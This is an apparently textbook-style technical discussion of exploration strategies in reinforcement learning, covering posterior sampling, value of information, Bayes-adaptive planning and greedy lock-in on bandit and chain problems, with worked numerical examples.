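Consider a chain of ten states. In each state the learner can move on, for a reward of −0.1, or turn back, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. Under the learner's prior, there is a 20 per cent chance of a reward of 4 beyond the tenth state and an 80 per cent chance of nothing there. The whole trip therefore returns either 3 or −1, and −0.2 on average, so a greedy learner turns back at once in every episode.

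A learner that draws new Q-values in every state will favour moving on only half the time if the posteriors of the two actions overlap enough. It then reaches the end with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes. Drawing a complete model does not help if the learner draws a new one in every state. Each model has a 20 per cent chance of containing the reward, so all ten contain it in about one in ten million episodes.

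Another learner samples one model at the start of each episode and acts on it throughout. In one episode in five, the sampled model contains the reward, so the learner goes all the way to the end and finds out in that single visit whether the reward is there.

Strens criticized learners that resample as often as possible in 2000, arguing that keeping one hypothesis for several steps makes exploration consistent, much as a person tests one idea through a course of action before forming another. Osband and colleagues make the same criticism of the 1998 form of Q-value sampling. Frequent resampling may also explain why sampling did not shorten episodes in the voltage study.

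### Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

The method that Strens proposed is now known as posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave it its first regret guarantee. The learner starts with a prior over complete models of the system, and in each episode it does the following:

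1. It draws one model from the posterior, given all the data so far.
2. It computes the best policy for that model.
3. It follows this policy for the whole episode, even if the results look disappointing along the way.
4. It updates the posterior with the rewards and transitions it observed.

In a task without natural episodes, such as voltage control, the designer has to decide when to redraw. Strens suggested redrawing after a fixed number of steps, related to how far ahead the learner needs to plan. Osband and colleagues also tried starting a new episode whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair had doubled, a rule from an older algorithm. Redraws become rarer under this rule as the data accumulate.

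The regret bound rests on a simple observation. Let $M^*$ be the true model, $M_k$ the model drawn for episode $k$, and $\mu^*$ and $\mu_k$ the best policies for each. Given the data so far, $M^*$ and $M_k$ have the same distribution, so the best achievable values in the two models have the same expectation. One can therefore replace the other in the expected regret:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{M^*}_{\mu^*} - V^{M^*}_{\mu_k}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{M_k}_{\mu_k} - V^{M^*}_{\mu_k}\right]$$

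The left side involves the unknown optimal policy, while the right side compares the value of the learner's own policy in the drawn model with its value in the real system. If these two values differ much, the learner is visiting states where its model is wrong, and those visits supply the data that correct the model.

The rest of the proof adds up these errors. The difference in value is a sum of one-step prediction errors along the path the learner takes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the error at a pair visited $N$ times is at most about $H\sqrt{S/N}$. Over all $T$ steps, the terms $1/\sqrt{N}$ add up to at most about $2\sqrt{SAT}$, so the expected regret is

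$$\tilde{O}\left(HS\sqrt{AT}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ means that the average loss per step halves each time the learner's experience quadruples.

This guarantee averages over systems drawn from the prior. If the real system belongs to a group with a prior probability of one in a thousand, the expected regret within that group could be up to a thousand times the bound. This larger bound would grow with $T$ at the same rate, but an engineer with a poor prior might wait a very long time for the benefit.

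Osband and colleagues tested PSRL on RiverSwim, a chain of six states. Swimming left always succeeds and earns a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. They compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that follows the best policy for the most favourable model consistent with the data. The table gives the average regret over 20 simulations of 10,000 steps. The random problems have ten states and five actions.

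| Problem | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, reset every 20 steps | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random problems, reset every 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random problems, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

UCRL2 and posterior sampling have similar regret bounds, yet UCRL2's measured regret was 6 to 34 times as high. Osband and colleagues attribute this to how UCRL2 builds its optimistic model. It sets a separate confidence limit for each state and action, then assumes the most favourable value for all of them at once, which is far less likely than any one value being that favourable. Posterior sampling instead uses a single draw from the posterior, which rarely errs in the same direction for every state and action.

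The bound is too loose to predict these results. With the constants from the proof, it allows a regret of about 318,000 over 10,000 steps of RiverSwim with resets, where the learner's actual regret was 69. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as the theorem assumes, regret can never exceed the number of steps, and the bound drops below that trivial limit only after about 16 million steps.

Osband and Van Roy (2016) narrowed the gap in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* by reducing the bound to $\tilde{O}(H\sqrt{SAT})$, a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ smaller. Their proof requires a prior that treats the outcomes of different state-action pairs as independent. This is a serious restriction in control, where one unknown, such as the load on a grid, affects the response to every action.

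Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, remove the restriction by proving the same rate for any prior, however it correlates rewards and transitions. Their result covers problems whose rules may change from step to step within an episode. No algorithm can achieve a better worst-case rate on these problems, apart from logarithmic factors. If the rules are the same at every step, the best possible rate is lower by a factor $\sqrt{H}$, and the theorem does not show that PSRL achieves it.

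Their proof is difficult because the drawn model's errors and the values computed from that model depend on each other. A model that overstates the chance of reaching some state may also overstate that state's value. Bounding the error for every possible set of values at once introduces the extra $\sqrt{S}$. Goo and Hong instead compare both the drawn model and the true one with the observed transition frequencies, which splits the error into three parts. Two parts each compare the frequencies with one of the models, using that model's own values, and avoid the extra factor. The third contains the difference between the two sets of values. This difference shrinks as the learner improves, so the extra factor affects only a term that hardly grows with the number of episodes.

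Ignoring constants and logarithms, that term is still larger than the main term until the number of episodes exceeds $S^3AH$. This is 100,000 episodes for a problem with ten states, five actions and 20 steps per episode. The theorem also assumes that the learner can draw exactly from its posterior and solve each drawn model exactly, which is rarely possible when the model is a neural network.

### Q-learning with posterior sampling

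PSRL has to solve a complete model in every episode. Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, avoid this with an algorithm called PSQL, which stores only a mean $\hat Q$ and a visit count $n$ for each action in each state at each step of the episode. The learner draws a value for every available action from a normal distribution with mean $\hat Q$ and variance $64H^3/(n+1)$, and takes the action with the highest draw. It then forms a *target* $z$, the reward plus an estimate of the next state's value, and updates the mean:

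$$\hat Q \leftarrow (1-\alpha_n)\,\hat Q + \alpha_n z, \qquad \alpha_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n}$$

The algorithm gives recent targets more weight than an ordinary average, which would use $\alpha_n = 1/n$, because early targets come from poor estimates of the next state. With 32 steps per episode, the 33rd target counts for 51 per cent of the new mean instead of 3 per cent.

The plain version of the algorithm estimates the next state's value as the highest fresh draw in that state. Agrawal and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for this version. Their proof requires the estimates to be optimistic (at least as high as the true values) with reasonable probability. An estimate at one step is reliably optimistic only if the estimate at the next step is too. If each of ten steps independently halves the chance of optimism, the estimate at the first step is optimistic only once in 1,024 times.

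The usual remedy, drawing several values for each action and using the highest, inflates the errors here. With $J$ draws, the possible error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{J}$ at each step back through the episode. Even two draws would multiply it by 32 over 10 steps and by about 65,000 over 32 steps.

PSQL therefore uses a single draw to choose actions and several to compute the target. To compute the target, the learner finds the action with the highest *mean* in the next state, draws $J$ values from that action's distribution, and uses the largest. If it used the largest draw over all actions, it could pick an action that it hardly ever performs, so that action's uncertainty would not shrink. The action with the highest mean is safer because, with a fixed minimum probability, it is not much more uncertain than the action the learner takes. With ten states, two actions and 1,000 episodes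 of 32 steps, the formula for $J$ gives about 110 draws per update at a confidence level of 95 per cent.

The resulting bound is $\tilde{O}(H^2\sqrt{SAT})$, a factor of $H$ above the theoretical minimum. Unlike the PSRL bounds, it holds with high probability for every system, including those with low prior probability. But Q-learning with optimistic bonuses has bounds at least as good, so these bounds are no reason to prefer sampling.

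Agrawal and colleagues tested PSQL on chains of 7 to 14 states and on four-by-four grids with holes that end the episode, with ten random versions of each. The plain version of PSQL had the lowest regret and varied least between runs, ahead of two other randomised methods and a learner with optimistic bonuses. The modified version did somewhat worse but still clearly beat the optimistic learner. They tuned the algorithms' exploration constants for these environments and did not include PSRL or VPI.

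The experiments also used far less randomness than the theorem requires. With 32 steps per episode, the theorem's standard deviation for an untried action is about 1,450, or 45 times the largest possible return. In the experiments it was 0.14 times the largest value, so the bound does not apply to the learners that performed well.

Optimistic starting values can let PSQL explore well, even though the argument from the chain suggests that drawing new values at every step should make it explore badly. Suppose a plain PSQL learner enters the ten-state chain with every estimate at 4, the highest possible reward, and with the standard deviation from the experiments. In a state where it has tried neither action, or only moving on, it turns back about half the time. The first time it turns back, it gets a return of 0, and because $\alpha_1 = 1$ the estimate for turning back falls to 0. The estimate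 for moving on stays near 4 because the next state's estimated value is still high. The gap between the two estimates is nearly five standard deviations of the difference between the draws, so the learner almost never turns back there again. It therefore reaches the end after at most about ten failures, rather than a thousand.

Fresh draws therefore do harm mainly when the learner's estimates in early states do not reflect what it might find in later ones. The learner can connect the two by keeping one model for the whole episode or by passing optimistic values back through the updates.

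Devices that make a proof possible can also slow learning down. Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, modified RandomizedQ, another sampling-based form of Q-learning with a proven regret bound. They made three changes:

- *Backward updates.* The learner updates its estimates from the last step of the episode to the first. In the ten-state chain, a reward at the end then affects the first state after one trip, whereas forward updates need ten.
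- *Lower starting values.* RandomizedQ starts its estimates at twice the highest possible return, as its proof requires. The new version starts them at the highest possible return.
- *Prompt updates.* The learner uses each observation immediately and no longer resets its exploratory estimates from time to time.

Results are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 100. In the "combination lock", one wrong action in five steps ruins the episode, and an easily found lock gives a quarter of the best lock's reward.

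| Version | Combination lock | Chain of 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| RandomizedQ | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Backward updates only | 21.6 | 43.9 |
| Lower starting values only | 47.4 | 47.0 |
| Prompt updates only | 57.4 | 20.7 |
| All three changes | 78.8 | 61.8 |

The differences between the first and last rows are much larger than the confidence intervals, although the chain results come from only five seeds. Prompt updates helped a great deal in the lock but not at all in the chain, so the best remedy depends on the problem.

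### Facts that are useful only together

A learner using VPI reaches the end of the ten-state chain in its first episode. The value of moving on from the first state is 3 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, so perfect information about it is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Adding this to the mean of −0.2 gives a score of 0.4, compared with 0 for turning back. The learner therefore moves on, and it does the same in every later state for the same reason.

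This success depends on VPI's unrealistic assumption that one trial reveals an action's true value. The first step actually reveals nothing about the reward at the end. The knowledge gradient, which measures the value of a single real observation, would give that step an information value of zero, so the learner would turn back.

VPI fails when a decision depends on several facts that the learner has to discover separately. Suppose one option is known to be worth 0, and an alternative is worth

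$$X_1 + X_2 - 1.5$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other. The alternative is worth −1.5 on average. If the learner finds out that $X_1$ is +1, the average rises to −0.5, which is still below 0. If $X_1$ is −1, the average falls to −2.5. Neither result changes the decision, so perfect information about $X_1$ is worth exactly 0, and so is perfect information about $X_2$.

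With probability 1/4, both values are +1. The alternative is then worth 0.5, and the learner switches to it. Knowing both values is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

If discovering each fact reduces the reward by 0.01, a good plan is to check $X_1$ first and to check $X_2$ only if $X_1$ turns out to be +1. The checks reduce the reward by 0.015 on average, leaving a net gain of 0.11. A learner that values the facts one at a time checks neither, because each fact has zero value on its own. Multiplying that value by the number of future decisions does not help, since the result is still zero.

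Posterior sampling also misses this plan. In any model that the learner draws, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have definite values, so checking them would add cost without providing information. The learner instead tries the alternative directly whenever both drawn values are +1, which happens a quarter of the time. The first trial has an average cost of 1.5, a hundred times the cost of checking. In their 2017 paper, Osband and colleagues acknowledge that problems with complex information structures allow much more efficient exploration than Thompson sampling.

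A simple precaution is to keep exploring occasionally even when the calculated value of information is zero. Sanner, Goetschalckx and colleagues use VPI in *Bayesian Real-time Dynamic Programming* to decide which states a planner should evaluate next in a model it already knows. When VPI is zero for every possible next state, their algorithm still continues with a small probability (0.001 in the experiments), because the result may matter for an earlier state. On a racetrack problem, the algorithm needed up to three times less computing time than its best competitor to find a comparable policy. But continuing at random would be a slow way to discover a combination of ten facts.

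### Planning over beliefs

The exact solution is a plan for the *Bayes-adaptive* problem, whose states are pairs $(s, b)$, where $s$ is the state of the system and $b$ is the posterior over models. With $n$ steps left, the best achievable value is

$$V_n(s,b) = \max_a \sum_{r,\,s'} P(r, s' \mid s, a, b)\,\bigl[\,r + V_{n-1}(s', b')\,\bigr]$$

where $b'$ is the posterior after the learner observes reward $r$ and next state $s'$. The formula needs no exploration bonus. An informative action leads to beliefs from which the learner will decide better, and that improvement is already part of $V_{n-1}$.

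In the ten-state chain, whether the learner should make the trip depends on how many episodes remain. With one left, the trip loses 0.2 on average and the information has no further use, so the learner should turn back. With two left, the first trip has a 20 per cent chance of finding the reward, and if it does, the second earns 3. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, so the learner should go at once. Posterior sampling goes one time in five however many episodes remain, so it is sometimes wrong in both cases. VPI always goes, which is a mistake in the last episode.

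Planning several steps ahead is difficult because there are so many possible futures. With five actions and two possible rewards, there are 10²⁰ different histories of 20 steps. If the problem has a single state, the order of events does not matter, and the learner can summarise these histories by about ten million sets of counts. With many states, it needs a separate count for every transition, and the number of possible beliefs quickly becomes too large to handle. In *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization*, Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) cite results showing that, in general, no efficient method can even approximate the optimal plan with a guarantee. The best-known exception is the discounted bandit problem, which the Gittins index solves.

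Their own method looks ahead only from the learner's current beliefs. Ordinary *sparse sampling* builds a tree in which the learner tries every action, simulates a few outcomes of each, updates its beliefs, and repeats. With five actions and five simulated outcomes of each, the tree has 625 branches at depth two and nearly ten million at depth five.

Bayesian sparse sampling concentrates the same amount of computation on the more promising branches. At each decision in the simulated future, the program draws a model from the beliefs it would have there and follows the action that is best in that model. The tree grows gradually until it reaches a fixed size. At the end of each branch, the program multiplies the highest expected reward by the number of steps left. It then works backwards, averaging over outcomes and taking the maximum over actions. The learner performs the action with the highest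 result in the completed tree, so the random draws determine only which branches are explored.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with VPI, Thompson sampling and several simpler rules, over horizons of 5 to 20 steps and at least 1,000 repetitions. On bandits with five separate actions, both kinds of lookahead collected more reward than the rules without it, including a VPI learner that used a similar amount of computation. The Bayesian tree had little advantage over the ordinary one there, but it was clearly better when the actions formed a continuous range and similar actions had similar rewards. Part of that advantage may arise because VPI and ordinary sparse sampling had to choose from candidate actions picked uniformly at random. Thompson sampling tended to explore too much, as expected with so few steps left.

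These problems are simple enough that planning in a known model takes almost no computation, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a large maze or a power grid. Tree depth is also a limit. Wang and colleagues set the size of their trees to match ordinary ones of depth one or two. Detecting the value of checking $X_1$ and $X_2$ would require a depth of two, and the chain would require a depth of ten.

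### Rewarding information itself

A simpler approach is to reward the learner directly for information, whether or not it affects a decision. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, scores each action by its expected reward plus the information it should yield. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares active inference agents with Bayes-UCBVI, which adds a bonus for uncertainty about the value of the next state. Under a fixed reward, both kinds of agent have the same posterior, and their greedy versions differ only in the exploration term. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

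When the reward stays fixed, plain information gain works badly as an exploration bonus. The expected information about an action's effects shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of trials, but the typical error in the action's estimated value shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus soon becomes too small to make up for an unlucky underestimate. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a problem with four states and two actions in which a greedy agent with this bonus has a probability of at least 1/24 of permanently stopping taking the best action, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

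Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it by the range of possible values corrects the growth of regret to $\sqrt{T}$. The bound is still higher than that of Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of the square root of the number of possible next states, which is about 3 when there are ten. It is higher because the agent explores until it knows all the transition probabilities, although it only needs to know their effect on value.

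Curiosity about observations can be even more misleading. Kandemir and Çelikok describe an agent that knows the transitions and rewards but still prefers a worse action because it produces many different observations. VPI would be zero here.

The study does not analyse VPI, but the argument about rates raises a concern about it too. Suppose an action's estimated value is 1 point below the best action's known value, and single returns have a standard deviation of 4. As trials of that action increase from 100 to 400, the estimate's typical error halves and plain information gain falls to a quarter, while VPI falls from 0.0008 to about 0.00000001. A learner using VPI then has almost no reason to check the estimate, even if bad luck has made it too low.

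Information gain has an advantage when the goal changes in response to what the agent has learned. For example, a grid operator might use a controller's data to set a new target that depends on the transitions the controller has estimated least accurately. Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is reliable for any goal fixed in advance, but not for one chosen in this way, and its regret can then grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes. The corrected information bonus does not depend on the goal, so it remains large enough whichever goal is chosen. However, it causes more exploration than a single fixed goal would need, which in the worst case raises regret by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$. No agent that ignores what past goals reveal about the system can avoid this increase.

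## When greedy selection locks in a wrong estimate

A greedy learner can get stuck on an inferior action after one unlucky trial, even in a problem with one state and no delayed rewards.

### One unlucky trial

Suppose action 1 succeeds 60 per cent of the time and action 2 succeeds 40 per cent, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The learner tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward. If action 1 fails and action 2 succeeds on those first tries, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the averages are 0 and 1. Later failures lower action 2's average, but it can never reach 0 after one success, so the learner never tries action 1 again.

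Ties raise the figure. Both actions fail on their first trials in 24 per cent of runs. The learner then picks at random until one succeeds, and 40 per cent of the time that is action 2. This brings the total to about 26 per cent, not counting runs in which both actions succeed at first. In each locked-in run the learner loses 0.2 per step for ever, so expected regret grows by at least 0.05 per step.

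Extra initial trials reduce the risk of lock-in only slowly when the two actions have similar success rates. After ten trials of each action, the chance that action 1 has failed every time is only 0.01 per cent, but greedy selection can still abandon it permanently after some successes if its average is below the lowest value that action 2's average ever reaches. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, prove that with $N_0$ initial trials of each action, the probability of never choosing the better one again is at least proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_0}$ if the two success rates differ by less than about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. A hundred times as much initial data therefore lowers this bound only tenfold. For wider gaps, the bound falls exponentially with $N_0$ times the squared gap.

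The square root comes from two ordinary pieces of bad luck occurring together. After $N_0$ trials, the better action's average has a fair chance of being about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$ too low. The worse action's average must then stay above that level forever. The chance of this is roughly proportional to how far the level is below the worse action's true success rate, and that distance is also about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$.

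### Decoys

In this example, trials of one action reveal nothing about the other. Actions in a control problem are usually related, which can keep a greedy learner from getting stuck on a suboptimal action, but does not always. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out exactly when it does. The paper represents the learner's prior knowledge by a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of reward functions, each of which gives an average reward for every action. The true function $f^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, but the learner does not know which member it is. At each step, the greedy learner picks the function in $\mathcal{F}$ that best fits its data by least squares and takes the action with the highest average reward under that function.

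A *decoy* is a function $f_{\text{dec}}$ in $\mathcal{F}$ whose best action $a_{\text{dec}}$ satisfies

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the truly best action. The decoy is right about the reward of its own preferred action and wrong about which action is best. A learner that adopts it gets the rewards it expects, so nothing prompts it to change its mind.

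For example, suppose the average reward for holding a generator's set-point at $a$ is $50 - 10{,}000(a - 1.00)^2$. The controller knows the curvature but not the location or height of the peak. One decoy is $46 - 10{,}000(a - 0.98)^2$. A greedy controller that believes this decoy holds the set-point at 0.98 and receives 46 on average, as predicted. A trial at 0.99 would return about 49 where the decoy predicts 45, but the controller has no reason to try it. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost every quadratic reward function of known curvature has a decoy of this kind, once the actions and parameters are restricted to a fine grid.

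A problem without decoys is *self-identifiable*, meaning that knowing any suboptimal action's true average reward is enough to show that it is suboptimal. One example is a problem with two actions whose average rewards add up to a known total. If the total is 1 and the learner finds that one action averages 0.4, the other must average 0.6.

The same set $\mathcal{F}$ can contain a decoy for one true function and not for another, because greedy selection corrects overestimates by acting on them but has no such way of correcting underestimates. Suppose a standard action is worth 1, and a new action is worth either 2 or 0.5. If the learner estimates 2 and the true value is 0.5, it tries the new action and discovers the mistake. If it estimates 0.5 and the true value is 2, it keeps taking the standard action and never finds out.

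The main theorem covers both cases. Let $K$ be the number of actions and $T_0$ the number of warm-up trials, which the learner does not choose. Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest non-zero difference, at any action, between the true function and another member of $\mathcal{F}$. If there is no decoy, then after $t$ steps

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma}\right)^2 O(\log t)$$

whatever the warm-up data. If there is a decoy and the warm-up consists of one trial of each action, the learner has a positive probability of choosing $a_{\text{dec}}$ for ever, and expected regret grows in proportion to time. Greedy selection therefore has sublinear regret for every amount of warm-up data if and only if no decoy exists.

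To prove the bound for problems without decoys, suppose the learner has taken a suboptimal action so often that the action's average reward is within $\Gamma/2$ of its true value. Any function that gives a different value for this action fits the data worse than the true function, because its squared error has grown with every trial. The best-fitting function therefore gives the action its correct value. By self-identifiability, the action is suboptimal under that function too, so the learner does not take it again.

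The proof of failure relies on an unlucky sequence of rewards. The warm-up result for every action except $a_{\text{dec}}$ falls within $\Gamma/2$ of the decoy's prediction, and the average reward of $a_{\text{dec}}$ always stays within $\Gamma/2$ of its true value, where $\Gamma$ is the gap between the decoy and the other functions. The decoy then always fits best. These conditions are independent because they concern different actions, so the probability of lock-in is at least the product of their probabilities.

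### How small the probability can be

The resulting lower bound on the probability of lock-in is $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2)}$. With ten actions and a gap of 0.1, the exponent is 1,000 times an unstated constant, so the bound is practically zero. With a noise standard deviation of 1, as in the theorem, a single warm-up result has at most a 4 per cent chance of falling within 0.05 of the decoy's prediction. The chance of this happening for nine actions together is below 3 in 10¹³.

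That is the probability of only one route to lock-in, and others may be far more likely, as the 26 per cent in the two-action example shows. But if the true probability is anywhere near the bound, a theorem about linear regret has little practical relevance to a run of 10,000 steps. The guarantee of success is just as loose, since with the same numbers $(K/\Gamma)^2$ is already 10,000 before the logarithm and the constant are included. The theorem identifies the problems in which lock-in is possible, but gives little indication of how often lock-in will happen.

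Success in a problem without decoys is also weak evidence in favor of greedy selection. Slivkins and colleagues show that any algorithm has sublinear regret in such a problem if it stops taking an action once the data establish, with high confidence, both the action's average reward and that the action is suboptimal.

### From actions to policies

Slivkins and colleagues extend the result to learning in episodes by replacing actions with complete policies. The learner follows a policy for an episode and observes the sequence of states and rewards. It then finds the model that makes the observed data most probable and adopts the best policy for that model.

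Here, a decoy is a wrong model whose best policy is suboptimal in the real system but produces the same distribution of observations and rewards there as in the model. In the ten-state chain with a possible reward of 4 at the end, the model without that reward is a decoy. Its best policy is to turn back at once, which produces the same observations and rewards whether or not the reward at the end exists.

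A wrong model has more difficulty matching a whole distribution than an average, so a controller that records every voltage during an episode can rule out some wrong models that would mislead one that records only the total reward. Others remain plausible however much the controller records. For example, a linear regulator can behave identically under a wrong model and the true one, and a learner penalized for using torque may leave a pendulum hanging motionless.

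The extension requires strong assumptions. The sets of policies, models, rewards and observations must all be finite, and the true model must be among the candidates. The probabilities that any two models assign to the same outcome may differ by at most a factor $B$. This excludes the simple form of the chain, because the final reward is certain in one model and impossible in the other. The theorem would cover the chain if noise were added to the reward.

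The proof of failure also assumes warm-up data on every policy that is optimal under at least one model. The number of episodes per policy is a constant times $(\ln B/\Gamma)^2 \log|\mathcal{M}|$, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of models and $\Gamma$ now measures how different their predictions are. For $B = 10$, $\Gamma = 0.1$ and 1,000 models, this is about 3,700 times the constant. Lock-in after so much data would be extremely unlikely. A real controller usually starts with far less data, and the theorem does not give its chance of lock-in.

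The theorem does not directly cover the greedy learner in the voltage study, because that learner compared separate Q-values instead of fitting complete models. But treating Q-values as unrelated, as Dearden and colleagues did, allows many decoys. For almost any suboptimal action, one can construct a decoy in which that action is best by leaving its value unchanged and lowering all the others.

### What a prior changes

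A Bayesian greedy learner can get stuck even when its prior is correct. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior mean of action 1 exceeds that of action 2 by $\Delta$. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if the system is drawn from the prior, there is a probability of at least $\Delta$ that the learner never tries action 2. This holds for any prior, including one in which the two actions' mean rewards are correlated.

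To prove this, let $Z$ be the posterior mean of action 1 minus that of action 2. If the learner's prior is correct, new data does not change $Z$ on average. The average of $Z$, measured when the learner first takes action 2 or at the end of the run if it never does, is therefore still $\Delta$. $Z$ is at most 0 in runs where the learner has switched and at most 1 in the others, so the share of runs without a switch must be at least $\Delta$.

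For example, suppose both success rates have uniform priors, action 1 has succeeded in two of three trials, and the learner has not tried action 2. The means are 0.6 and 0.5, so the theorem gives a probability of at least 10 per cent that the learner never tries action 2. If ties go to action 2, the learner switches as soon as action 1's later failures outnumber its later successes. For a true success rate $p$ above 0.5, the chance that it never switches is $(2p-1)/p$, and averaging over the posterior gives an exact probability of 37.5 per cent. Action 1 is often the better action when this happens, but in 8.75 per cent of all cases, action 2 is better and the learner never tries it. Averaged over all cases, these failures alone reduce the expected number of successes by 0.0125 per step, or 125 over 10,000 steps.

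Sampling and VPI respond differently to such a prior. In the earlier example, the new action is worth either 2 or 0.5. If $q$ is the prior probability that it is worth 2, its mean is $0.5 + 1.5q$, so a greedy learner tries it only if $q$ is above one third. Adding its VPI, which is $q$, lowers the threshold to 0.2. Sampling has no threshold and tries the new action on a fraction $q$ of visits until it learns the value. If $q$ is 0.1 and one trial reveals the value, greedy selection and VPI both lose an average of 0.1 per step indefinitely, while sampling loses about 1.35 in total. Sampling is therefore better if the task lasts more than about 14 steps.

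An optimistic prior is the usual way to keep greedy selection from locking in a wrong estimate. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore observe in *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) that it can make the danger of neglecting the best action arbitrarily small, though not zero. Suppose the learner starts with $m$ imaginary successes for each action, and the true success rates are again 0.6 and 0.4. If it settles on action 2 for ever, its estimate for action 2 approaches 0.4, so its estimate for action 1 must have fallen to 0.4 or below. The probability that this ever happens is at most about $e^{-m}$, or 0.7 per cent for five imaginary successes and 0.005 per cent for ten. With success rates of 0.51 and 0.49, however, the corresponding bound for ten imaginary successes is 44 per cent. The right amount of optimism therefore depends on the gap between the success rates, which the learner does not know, although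 a mistake loses less reward when the gap is small.

Banihashem and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a lasting bonus of $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ after $n$ trials. The probability of lock-in falls exponentially with $\eta$ but stays above zero for any fixed $\eta$. To remove linear regret, $\eta$ has to grow with the logarithm of the run length, as it does in UCB. Applying the bonus to a small random share of the learner's choices gives nearly the same protection as applying it at every step. Posterior sampling loses its protection if a designer clips the random draws to a confidence interval with fixed $\eta$. Cautious learners, which rank actions by a lower confidence limit, are also prone to lock-in, a drawback for designers who use them for safety.

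Planning a few steps ahead can still lock in a wrong estimate. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, study decision-makers who plan optimally for a short block of steps and then pass all their data to a successor. Each decision-maker can do nothing or try one of two actions at each step. The actions have success-or-failure rewards and Beta priors, and each trial carries a small penalty. For any fixed block length, the decision-makers have a positive probability of abandoning the better action after a few trials, because each explores only as far as it can benefit within its own block. With blocks of five steps and a uniform prior for that action, the failures in the proof involve at most five trials of it. Planning does help in some special cases. For example, if rewards have no noise and only the better of two results counts, the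 first decision-maker tries both actions.

### When greedy selection succeeds

Changes in conditions outside the learner's control can replace exploration. In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees some information, such as the current load, before each choice. Suppose the reward depends on load and solar output through two unknown coefficients that are the same for every action. The learner can then learn both coefficients while taking whichever action it prefers, as long as load and solar output do not always rise and fall together.

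Slivkins and colleagues prove that such linear problems have no decoys if the contexts for each action vary in every direction, independently of those for the other actions. Even very small variation is enough, although it slows learning. According to *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits* (2025), Bastani and colleagues showed that a greedy learner's regret in a two-action problem grows only logarithmically under one such diversity condition.

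The condition can fail in practice. Bae and Lee (2026), in *Logistic Bandits with $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{dT})$ Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, point out that diversity assumptions exclude contexts confined to a few dimensions, as readings from neighbouring buses may be. Slivkins and colleagues construct decoys for contexts of this kind. They also find decoys for almost all problems in which the learner knows only that similar contexts and actions have similar rewards, because data from one region are then little help in estimating rewards in distant ones. Control adds a further difficulty because a controller's actions influence the states it visits, whereas the contexts in these bandit problems arrive regardless of what the learner does. A controller that keeps the voltage steady, for example, removes some of the variation it could learn from.

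Greedy selection also does well when there are many good actions, because bad luck is unlikely to eliminate all of them. Suppose ten of a hundred actions each succeed 90 per cent of the time. Each has a 56 per cent chance that its average never drops below 0.8. If even one good action's average stays at or above 0.8, the learner cannot settle on an action with a success rate below 0.8, since the worse action's average would eventually fall below that of the good one. The chance that the averages of all ten drop below 0.8 at some point is 0.03 per cent.

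*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) develops the theory of this effect. For example, greedy selection has sublinear regret if the number of actions is much larger than the square root of the number of steps and the actions' average rewards are independent and uniformly distributed. In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor and Louëdec (2021) recommend greedy selection on a random subset of the actions as the best compromise for many problems of this type. The voltage task may have had the same advantage, because many joint set-points were available. Several probably restored the voltage about equally well, and a greedy learner needed to find only one.

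### Wrong estimates that cost nothing

A greedy learner can settle on the better action even if its estimate for the other action stays wrong permanently. In the two-action example, action 1 succeeds and action 2 fails on their first trials 36 per cent of the time. The learner then always takes action 1, so it never corrects its estimate of 0 for action 2, which should be 0.4. This error does not reduce reward, because action 1 is the better choice. This outcome is more common than lock-in on the worse action, so counting wrong Q-values would overstate the harm done by greedy selection.

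If the neglected action is not the best one, the error does not spread to earlier states, because the Bellman equation uses only the value of the best action in the next state. The error matters if the neglected action is really the best. In the voltage example, suppose the controller has settled on an action worth 15.6 in some state and neglected one worth 44.0. If another route is worth 30, the controller will avoid that state altogether, so the error also affects its choices in earlier states. A harmless error can also begin to matter when the task changes, for example when a generator fails and the controller has to choose among actions it had stopped trying.

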